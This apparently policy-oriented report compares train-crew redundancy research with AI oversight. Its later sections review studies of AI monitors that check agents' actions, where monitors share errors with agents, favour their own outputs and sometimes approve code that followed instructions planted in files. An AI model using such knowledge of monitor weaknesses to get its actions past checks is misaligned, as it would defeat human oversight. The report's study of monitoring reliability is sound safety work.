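This test requires a railroad to match a level of safety that nobody has measured. A railroad can explain how it would perform each of the conductor's tasks in another way, but it can't show that the replacement would catch as many of the engineer's errors, because nobody knows how many a conductor catches. An official could therefore reject almost any petition or accept almost any plausible plan, depending on how strict the official was. The railroads told the Eleventh Circuit that the standard was virtually impossible to meet, but the majority found they had not supported this claim. The agency's lawyer said at the hearing that the agency expected two people to remain the general rule.

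Two small railroads have petitioned the Federal Railroad Administration for approval to run trains with one-person crews. The agency's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026) describes First Coast Railroad's request, which covers its Fernandina and Kingsland lines. First Coast's letter is dated 8 May 2025, but the agency did not publish the notice until 14 April 2026, although its timetable normally allows 120 days from receiving a petition to deciding it. Georgia Central Railway applied in November 2025 for its Macon and Savannah lines, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia Trains Seek Solo Operator Approval from Feds* (2026). Comments on both petitions closed on 14 May 2026, and the agency does not appear to have announced a decision on either.

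First Coast Railroad plans to replace the conductor on the train with one on the ground, who would stay close by, handle switches and protect road crossings. An alerter would stop the train if the engineer collapsed. In *FRA Should Reject First Coast Railroad's Petition for One Person Train Crew* (2026), the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, objected that an alerter can't give first aid or call for help. It also questioned what the railroad would gain if the conductor had to stay near the train anyway.

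The unions said a second person helps in several situations, including emergencies, blocked crossings, mechanical faults and fatigue. They did not list catching a misread signal, although keeping a tired engineer alert comes close. First Coast's conductor would work from the ground and would not share a view or a screen with the engineer. This would make the conductor more independent in one respect, but the conductor would have little chance of seeing that the engineer was about to pass a red signal.

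Congress may replace part of the rule with a law. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026) proposes a Railway Safety Act that would require a certified conductor and a certified engineer on freight trains run by the largest railroads, with exceptions such as trains off the main line. An earlier rail safety bill failed in the previous Congress, according to *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* (Progressive Railroading, 2025). Nehls offered the new version as an amendment to the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion, five-year transportation bill (NACo, 2026). The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) approved the larger bill by 62 votes to 2 on 21 May.

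The Senate has been less receptive. In July, Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's public works committee, was leaning against attaching a rail safety measure to any extension of existing transportation law. In September, Jeans-Gail (2026) reported in *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup* that Congress had since passed a stopgap extending current policy while negotiations continued. The stopgap funds the government until 11 December. The two-person requirement still appears to rest on the agency's rule alone.

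The Nehls amendment would also change the accident forms to require the weight of the train, but that provision would not require railroads to report how many people were in the cab.

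## What laboratory experiments on paired monitors found

Since the 1990s, psychologists have planted errors in simulated cockpits, chemical plants and inspection lines and had people monitor them alone or in pairs. In several of these experiments, pairs did little better than one person. Because the researchers planted the errors, they know how many there were, who missed each one and which ones both people missed, information that railroads don't have.

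### Relying on a machine and relying on a colleague

Automation bias occurs when people rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. They may favour the aid's output even when other information contradicts it, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out, as when a crew runs through a work zone at full speed because the PTC screen showed no restriction. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when an engineer speeds up because the screen shows a higher limit than the sign beside the track.

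Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. People pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly when others join in. Social loafing also affects how well people keep watch. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

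People are more likely to loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when the two people's work overlaps, according to Cymek's *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024). All three conditions hold for a conductor who watches signals beside a competent engineer. But people can also work harder when someone else is present, especially on simple, familiar tasks, and some try harder to make up for a weak partner. Whether a second person raises or lowers effort therefore has to be measured for each kind of work.

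### Student crews and a fallible aid

Skitka first measured automation bias in people working alone. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. For half of them, a computerised aid announced when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft reached a marker. The aid stayed silent on 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

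The instructions had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The students also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds, which resembles social loafing with a machine in place of a human colleague. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84.

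Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, in a study published with Mosier and Burdick in 2000. It used 48 pairs of students and 48 individuals. In each pair, the "pilot" worked the joystick and buttons. The "co-pilot" helped to watch the gauges and map while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for radio and navigation work. The aid missed six events and gave six false instructions. The overall average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either.

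This is good evidence that the two students' errors were not independent, but weak evidence that the co-pilot was useless. If a lone student missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, two independent monitors would both have missed about 0.57. Given the spread of scores, an experiment of this size had a better than 90% chance of detecting that difference. If the co-pilot had caught only 30% of the pilot's misses, the pair would have missed about 1.3 on average, and the experiment would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the improvement.

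The set-up also gave the co-pilot little time to intervene. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so the co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice the gauge and tell the pilot within that time. When the aid gave a false instruction, the pilot could press the button before the co-pilot spoke. Skitka scored only the crew's final response, so a co-pilot who noticed but spoke too late counted the same as one who never noticed. Conductors have the same difficulty when a dispatcher calls just before a signal, though they usually have more than ten seconds.

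Participants who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors, averaging 2.59 compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of these measures reduced omission errors, probably because people have no reason to look for a problem the aid has missed, whereas a false instruction gives them something to check.

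### Professional aircrews

Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, tested crews of professional pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that they also showed automation bias. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify had any effect, so the improvement Skitka found among students may not carry over to experienced crews.

The comparison with lone pilots is less reliable. Skitka's report describes a companion experiment with pilots at NASA that had no one-person control group, so the only available comparison was with earlier studies of pilots flying alone. Small differences between the simulations could hide a modest benefit from the second pilot.

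Mosier and colleagues also found that a false engine-fire warning produced "phantom memory" in crews, as it had in single pilots. People with phantom memory remember seeing evidence that they expected but that was not there. An engineer and conductor who both remember a green signal may therefore both be wrong, and investigators should give little weight to their agreement, especially if the two have already talked about what happened.

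### Two people monitoring one automated system

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured how much each person checked, which Skitka had not done. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they used mental arithmetic to order supplies, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. They had to click on two readings to verify a diagnosis.

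*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an early version of the experiment, in which 46 people monitored a system either alone or believing that a crewmate was monitoring it too. Those who believed they had a crewmate checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. But people working alone checked nearly everything, so there was little room for a pair to do better.

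*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) compared the combined checks of a pair with those of a person working alone. The 36 participants, nearly all students, saw 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. Partners sat on either side of a partition and could not talk or see what the other had checked. The table also includes a calculated figure for two independent people who each check as often as someone working alone.

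| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share not fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 22% |
| One person who had a partner | 85 | 41% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 13% |
| Two independent people with no loss of effort (calculated) | 137 | 5% |

In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, a pair left 19 diagnoses unchecked, 40% fewer than the roughly 32 left by a lone person. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few participants that doesn't mean there was no benefit. The results therefore don't quite support their conclusion that social loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. The automated system never failed during the experiment, so nobody knows how many failures people would have missed by leaving diagnoses unchecked.

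The partners did not tend to skip the same checks. Each left 41% of diagnoses unchecked, but when one partner skipped a diagnosis, the other skipped it only about 32% of the time. With so few pairs, the difference may be due to chance. The pair fell short of the calculated figure because each person checked less, not because they skipped the same diagnoses.

Pairs had a clear lead at the start, but it had almost disappeared after about eight minutes. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. If partners' checking keeps declining over several hours, a 48-minute experiment will underestimate the problem on a long train journey.

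In two experiments, Cymek (2018, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*) had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined performance was no better than one person's.

A 25% loss from loafing is more likely to cancel the benefit of a partner when people already do very well alone. If a lone person finds eight out of nine failures, partners who each find a quarter fewer will find six out of nine. Together they will find eight out of nine, the same as the lone person, if their misses are independent. On the same assumption, if a lone person finds only 60%, the partners will each find 45% and together about 70%.

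### What individual feedback changed

Loafing largely disappeared in Cymek's 2018 experiments when participants expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and pairs then did better than individuals. Manzey and colleagues had found that expecting feedback reduced loafing, but by less. The feedback was due only after the session, so it could not have taught participants how to do the task, and the effect came from knowing that somebody would look at their individual results.

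The effect of accountability on professional pilots was less clear. In a simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots more accountable for their performance than others, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots may have responded differently from students because pilots already expect others to judge their work, while students in a psychology experiment usually don't.

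Railroads would find it hard to give conductors individual feedback, because a silent check of a signal leaves no record. They could score conductors in a simulator or review cab recordings for times when the conductor should have spoken up. Recordings would also show whether the conductor called each signal before or after the engineer did. But if managers punish people for what they find, conductors may protect themselves by calling out every doubtful case, and engineers may learn to ignore the warnings. A private review would avoid some of this. For instance, the observers that the NTSB wanted Union Pacific to use could tell each conductor in confidence what they had noticed.

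### Knowing the first person's answer

When people check one after the other, as hospital staff do with medicines, the second may work "blind" or see the first person's result before starting. Conte and Jacobs argued in 1997 that how hard people work in a backup role depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is, and seeing a colleague get everything right gives them good reason to think it is very reliable.

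Cymek and Manzey tested this in 2022 with quality checks in the simulated chemical plant. When the second person could not see the first person's results, neither of them loafed. A second person who could see the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects. In both versions, the pairs still found more defects than people working alone. In an earlier document-checking experiment, which Cymek also describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

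Cymek's 2024 experiments found less loafing. Participants looked for the letter E in 320 images made to resemble breast X-rays, only a tenth of which contained one. In the blind version, 60 people each worked either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. People working alone found about 40% of the letters, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people performing like those who worked alone would together have found about 64%.

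That comparison makes the pairs look better than independent, but people in pairs also did slightly better individually than people working alone. First inspectors missed about 50% of the letters and second inspectors 54%. If their misses had been independent, 27% of the letters would have been missed by both. The actual figure was 29%, a correlation of only about 0.07. Although their misses were nearly independent, second inspectors still missed 58% of the letters that first inspectors had missed, because the task was hard for anyone working at that speed.

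In the other version, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 spent by first inspectors but not significantly less than the 7.6 spent by people working alone. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine remaining letters, almost the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone.

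Cymek suggests that having only one task made the second inspectors loaf less than those in the 2022 experiment. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, conductors are most likely to trust the engineer's reading of a signal when they are busy with the radio or paperwork.

Neither version tested whether second inspectors would reject something their partner had wrongly marked, though they sometimes had to find letters their partner had apparently missed. A conductor has to reject a partner's error when the engineer calls "clear" at a yellow signal. The safest order would be for the conductor to call the signal first, at least some of the time, so that the engineer's call can't influence the conductor's. The engineer would then hear the conductor's reading first, so keeping both readings independent would require the crew to write them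 down or otherwise commit to them separately. That is hardly practical at every signal on a busy line, but crews could do it in a simulator to find out how often they disagree.

### Looking at a defect without noticing it

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. For about 90 minutes, 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. Some worked alone. The others received boards that a robot appeared to have inspected, with the defects already marked. (The robot only imitated the movements of an inspection, and the researchers had placed the marks.) All the marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter, the robot left five defects unmarked.

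Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. Those working after the robot therefore missed 34%, more than twice the 15% missed by those working alone. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test. Using that test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, but the experiment needs repeating with more people.

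Both groups spent about the same time searching, covered about the same area of each board, and reported similar effort. The researchers suggest that the robot's partners kept moving the search window over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They compare this with an earlier study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

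If this explanation is correct, measures of where people look will miss part of the problem. Eye-tracking, which Rosenhand and colleagues suggested for train crews, would record a yellow signal as checked even if the conductor glanced at it without taking it in. Asking the conductor to say what the signal showed would be a better test. The robot experiment is also closer to approving an AI agent's actions than to a conductor's job, since the machine acts first and is nearly always right.

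### Train simulators

Federal Railroad Administration researchers have used the agency's full locomotive cab simulator to study errors with PTC and the energy management software Trip Optimizer. *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022) describes ten short runs by three professional engineers. One engineer overlooked a request from Trip Optimizer for track information and then didn't notice that it had returned control to him. An engineer also failed to stop at a road crossing where the dispatcher had ordered a stop, and one exceeded a speed limit by 40%.

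Three errors in ten runs are too few to give a useful rate. The researchers recommended copying the automation displays to the conductor's side of the cab. They also called for more research on the benefit of having a conductor notice an error and warn the engineer, a figure missing from the crew-size dispute.

A larger experiment followed, with sixteen professional crews, each made up of an engineer and a conductor, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Browse Research* list. Each crew drove a 17-mile route several times, with and without automation. The agency's plan, *Experimental Investigation of Automation-induced Human Error in the Locomotive Cab*, included a radio call from the dispatcher that both people would hear just before an important change on the automation display. The call was meant to distract them at the same moment, giving both a common cause for missing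 the change.

Every run had two people in the cab, so the comparison shows how automation affects a crew's errors but not what the conductor adds. Researchers could measure the conductor's contribution by having the same engineers also drive alone in the simulator. Even without solo runs, they could estimate how often the conductor misses something the engineer has missed (the conditional miss rate) by recording separately what each person noticed. The plan gave each crew eight chances to notice a trespasser or a raised crossing gate, or 128 across sixteen crews. If engineers missed a fifth of them, there would be about 26 misses. If conductors also missed half of those, the estimate would be 50%, give or take roughly 19 percentage points. This estimate would be imprecise, but much better than a dependence level chosen by judgement.

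### How much of this applies in a cab?

Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Most participants were students with a few minutes' practice, working with a stranger on a task that could not hurt them. A conductor has years of experience and may die if the engineer passes a red signal. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey also prevented partners from talking, whereas members of a train crew remind each other to check and ask each other about anything odd.

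Other features of the experiments probably make their results too favourable. People in a laboratory know they are being studied, which tends to reduce loafing. The sessions lasted about an hour or two, whereas the crew at Clarkston had been on duty for more than ten hours. Errors were also far more common than on a railway, and people generally miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 of every 100 events, while a conductor may go months without seeing the engineer misread a signal.

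The professional aircrews are the closest match to a train crew, and they showed automation bias. But they were flying a simulator, and two pilots share the flying more equally than an engineer and conductor share the driving. The experiments justify expecting some loss of checking in a cab, especially when the conductor is busy and the engineer or PTC has a long record of being right. The 25% loss found in Berlin can't be assumed to apply to railroads.

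Even a good estimate of lost effort would cover only part of the problem. The gauges in Skitka's experiments and the readings in the Berlin chemical plant were always correct, so anyone who looked carefully could have found the correct value. At Burlington, the prospect of individual feedback might have made the three engineers look harder at the signal, but it would not have made the lights less confusing or changed what they expected to see.

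An invented example shows how much it matters whether the conductor fails to check a signal or checks it and makes the same mistake as the engineer. Suppose the engineer misreads 100 signals. The conductor doesn't check 25 of them and misreads a fifth of the other 75 in the same way, so 40 errors go uncaught. Halving the number of unchecked signals would reduce this to 30. Getting the conductor to check every signal would reduce it to 20, which is the most that feedback and better work arrangements could achieve. Catching the remaining 20 would require a clearer signal, a conductor with different information, or a system such as PTC that doesn't depend on someone reading the lights.

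## Whether a second AI would be a more independent monitor

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing code, running commands or sending email. An AI monitor is a model that reads those actions and flags or blocks the ones it classifies as wrong. It might review a code change before it goes into a product, or check whether a command is safe to run. Developers often use the same model for both jobs, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

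A monitor that is a copy of the agent's model is like a second engineer with the same training. A monitor from another developer is more like a conductor who trained at a different railroad, and it should be more independent unless both models learned from the same material. Researchers can ask hundreds of models the same thousands of questions, so they have counted the errors that models share, which nobody has done for train crews.

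### How often two models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

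On Helm, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, other things being equal. Agreement rose by more than 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared architecture (the network's basic design) about 8, and higher accuracy in both models about 5. Buying the monitor from another company therefore removes one source of shared error, but pairing two highly accurate models may increase shared error again.

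The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of the agent's errors that a monitor would miss. Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and objects when the agent's answer differs. If it is wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the agent's errors. On another 20%, it gives a different wrong answer, and the disagreement still exposes the agent's mistake. Similarly, a conductor who misread a yellow signal as red would still contradict an engineer who had called it green.

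Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each one assigns to every option. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts. Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 64.4% (0.8² + 0.2²/9). If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.3.

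Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets of hard problems tested.

Both studies assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two models with nothing else in common may both choose it, so some of the excess agreement comes from the questions. However, a monitor that makes the same mistake as the agent is no more useful when the question is the cause.

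A more capable monitor also makes fewer mistakes, which can offset the effect of a higher correlation. Suppose an agent and its monitor each miss 20% of problems, with a correlation of 0.3. By the earlier formula, the monitor misses 44% of what the agent missed. If a later pair each miss only 5%, but with a correlation of 0.4, the monitor misses 43%. The later agent makes far fewer errors, but its monitor catches about the same share of them.

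### Newer models and agents at work

Studies from 2026 show the same pattern in newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Differences in how much human annotators disagreed about the items explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, so the models seem to find different items hard than people do.

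Choosing a second AI from a different model family helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to check product descriptions, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The lower correlation is useful, but the errors are still far from independent.

Judging sentences is much simpler than watching an agent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) came closer to agents' real work by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote the missile-interception program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, more than one program failed on 429, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

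Twenty-one of the programs failed at least once. Among pairs of these programs, 34 of 52 (65%) from the same agent system failed exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) from different systems. Switching to another company's agent therefore reduced the share of identical failures by only 10 percentage points. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

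*PROBE* (2026) reports evidence from a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which searched software for bugs that human maintainers had fixed. When Luna found a bug in all nine of its runs, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too. When Luna never found it, the chance was 5%, compared with the 12% to 17% expected if the models' finds were unrelated within each type of bug. Another model would therefore be a poor way to look for what Luna consistently misses.

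Models stronger than most of those in these experiments are already in use. The newer results give no sign that the problem is disappearing, but they can't show how large it is for a particular agent and monitor.

### Models judging their own work

A model is worse at checking what it has just done than a copy working in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues showed ten models the same kinds of actions, either in a new conversation as material to assess or as something the model itself had just written. In a test on code, ratings made in a new conversation put a working change above a broken one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when the model rated its change in the same reply that produced it. In another test, when code appeared as the monitor's own work, the monitor was five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

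Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause this bias. The bias came from where the action appeared in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had actually produced it. A developer can therefore easily avoid much of it by starting a new conversation for the review. On the railroad, this would be like having a second engineer judge the braking instead of asking the first whether he had braked correctly.

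A new conversation doesn't stop a model from favouring answers like its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

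Some of this may be shared error rather than favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to pass a wrong answer it would have given itself, and hiding the author's name can't correct that. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the models' names changed the bias by only about 8%. However, *UDA* (2025) found that some judges underrated their own answers, with the bias on one set of questions ranging from −38% to +90%.

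### Why separately built models fail alike

The likely causes are hard to separate. Developers train on overlapping collections of text and use similar network designs and similar methods for turning a raw model into an assistant. Some also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation, which can pass on mistakes along with skills. It is as if a railroad trained its conductors from recordings of another railroad's engineers.

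The evidence on each cause is thin. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that shared architecture is a cause, but accurate models with different architectures also made similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and their early results suggested that an unusual architecture might not be enough to make a model different. Proving a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which they had no way to do.

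A developer can still look for models that behave differently without knowing why they do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used file-compression software to compare 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two answers with similar patterns take up less space compressed together than separately. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models with fewer patterns in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, after allowing for the length of the prompted answers and how often each character appeared in them. The association was modest, averaging about −0.2. Under majority voting, panels of five models chosen for having fewer patterns in common gave roughly a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels.

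### Choosing another developer's model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide some of the better evidence for using models from different developers. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and had models check one another's solutions. They measured how much more often approved solutions were right than solutions in general. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of its approved solutions are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when a model checked itself. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

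More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. One possible explanation, which has little to do with shared blind spots, is that some newer models already check their work as they go, so a second look by the same model has less left to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs of the Qwen3 family.

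A pair of different models can also find more errors because one of them is a better reviewer, rather than because they differ. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new conversation, found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, and the mixed pair's small lead over them could easily have been chance. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than the Claude pair simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

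Song's counts also show that GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. This figure is rough because the study is small, an automatic matching program decided which errors each review had found, and the records of Claude's reviews can't be checked against its original output. Claude had also planted the errors on purpose, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes without noticing, which are probably the ones a copy of Claude would do worst on.

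An example from mathematics has a similar problem. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), AI systems tried to solve an open problem, and models from two developers checked the attempts. On three of twelve occasions, a Gemini model approved an attempt that a GPT model rejected. Using both models protected the project from a bad choice of checker, since it would have announced a solution three times with Gemini alone. But GPT alone would also have blocked all three attempts.

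Other results are mixed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between different AI systems looking for errors planted in scientific papers, low enough for a second system to find a useful number of extra errors. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They had one model audit other models' findings on 300 factual claims, with all the models reading the same evidence. Using an auditor from another model family made the system's verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

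The way a system combines the models' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. If each monitor can block an action without a majority, only one has to detect a mistake to prevent it. But this also causes more false alarms, because any one monitor can block a good action.

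### Giving the monitor different information

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, separated the effect of using a different model from the effect of using different information. Their agents proposed changes to simulated databases, job schedulers and permission systems. Each proposal needed approval from two checks. The first was always the same small model reading a stored copy of the system's state, which was sometimes out of date. For example, the stored copy might still show a change as approved after someone had withdrawn permission for it. The second check used either the same model or a different one, and read either the same stored copy or one that was updated separately.

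The conditional miss rates in the last column follow from Zheng and colleagues' approval rates.

| Second check | Unsafe proposals it approved | Unsafe proposals both approved | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same data | 75% | 74% | 99% |
| Different model, same data | 64% | 63% | 84% |
| Same model, separate data | 37% | 33% | 44% |
| Different model, separate data | 25% | 23% | 31% |

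Running the same model again on the same data added almost nothing. A different model caught about one in six of the first check's misses, while the same model with separate data caught more than half. The conductor who counted a grain train's axles was also useful because the count provided separate data.

The size of this effect depends on the faults that Zheng and colleagues built into the test, many of which involved out-of-date data. If an agent mostly reasons badly from correct data, fresh data will help less and a different model may help more. Some of the second model's apparent advantage also came from being stricter. With the separate data, it rejected 63% of safe proposals, compared with 27% for the first model. In a further test on financial questions, separate data did not help, apparently because the small models couldn't judge the answers well with either set of data.

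A monitor also needs to know what the agent was supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer who sees only the code can check it only against itself, and may approve a program that has no internal errors but does the wrong thing. Song's results don't clearly support this, because GPT-5.4 scored almost the same with and without the original request. But many of the errors Song planted were false statements or contradictions, which a reviewer can spot without knowing what the user wanted.

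It is better to withhold the agent's explanation until the monitor has read the action and the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which a judging model shifted its score towards an earlier one it had seen, even when told to ignore it. An agent's assurance that its action is safe could influence the monitor in the same way, much as an engineer calling "clear" could influence a conductor who has not yet looked up.

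### Tests, rules and proof checkers

Positive train control is more independent than a conductor because it doesn't rely on reading signals through the windshield. Software can give an agent's monitor a similarly independent check. Zheng and colleagues tested several checks on a working database in 216 trials. Without a check, changes were unsafe in 21% of trials. Requiring approval from two different models, one with separate data, reduced this to 6% but also reduced the share of tasks completed safely from 79% to 41%. A fixed rule inside the database, which tested every safety condition at the moment of the change, allowed no unsafe changes, and 81% of tasks were completed safely.

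The rule's timing mattered as much as its independence. In some trials, another program altered the database after the models had approved the change, and no earlier check could have caught that. The rule also had to be complete. A version that didn't check whether the change was still permitted allowed unsafe changes in 13% of trials. PTC is similarly incomplete because it doesn't detect a car stopped on a crossing.

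Running a program is another way to check it without relying on a model's opinion, but a test finds only the faults it triggers. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had passed 200 tests, and 21 of them still contained faults. A program that fails 419 times in a million, as some combinations of these programs did, has only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. Tests can also contain the same misunderstanding as the program. If the agent that drew the wrong circle had written its own tests, it might well have made the same mistake when calculating the expected answers.

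Groups of three programs that decided by vote failed an average of 131 times per million tests, compared with 387 for single programs. The improvement came mainly from one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the single-program failures and which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing the best agent would have worked better than voting, although nobody could have known from the entry tests which agent that was.

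For mathematics and some software, a formal proof checker can go further. It verifies every logical step by fixed rules, so a confident tone or familiar style of argument doesn't affect the result. It would reject the kind of incomplete proof that can persuade a model acting as a reviewer. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so if an agent translates the problem wrongly, the checker will certify a correct proof of the wrong claim. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original, and a second model may misread the original in the same way as the first.

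### Where the comparison with a train crew breaks down

Fatigue probably disabled both men at Clarkston, but an AI monitor doesn't tire and can check the ten-thousandth action as carefully as the first. A person may lack the courage to contradict a senior colleague, whereas a developer can make an AI monitor's objection block the action automatically. The power to block matters because when Zheng and colleagues gave agents fresh, separate data and one chance to reconsider 192 unsafe proposals, about 70% were still unsafe afterwards. Unlike a train approaching a red signal, most agents' actions can also wait a few seconds for a decision.

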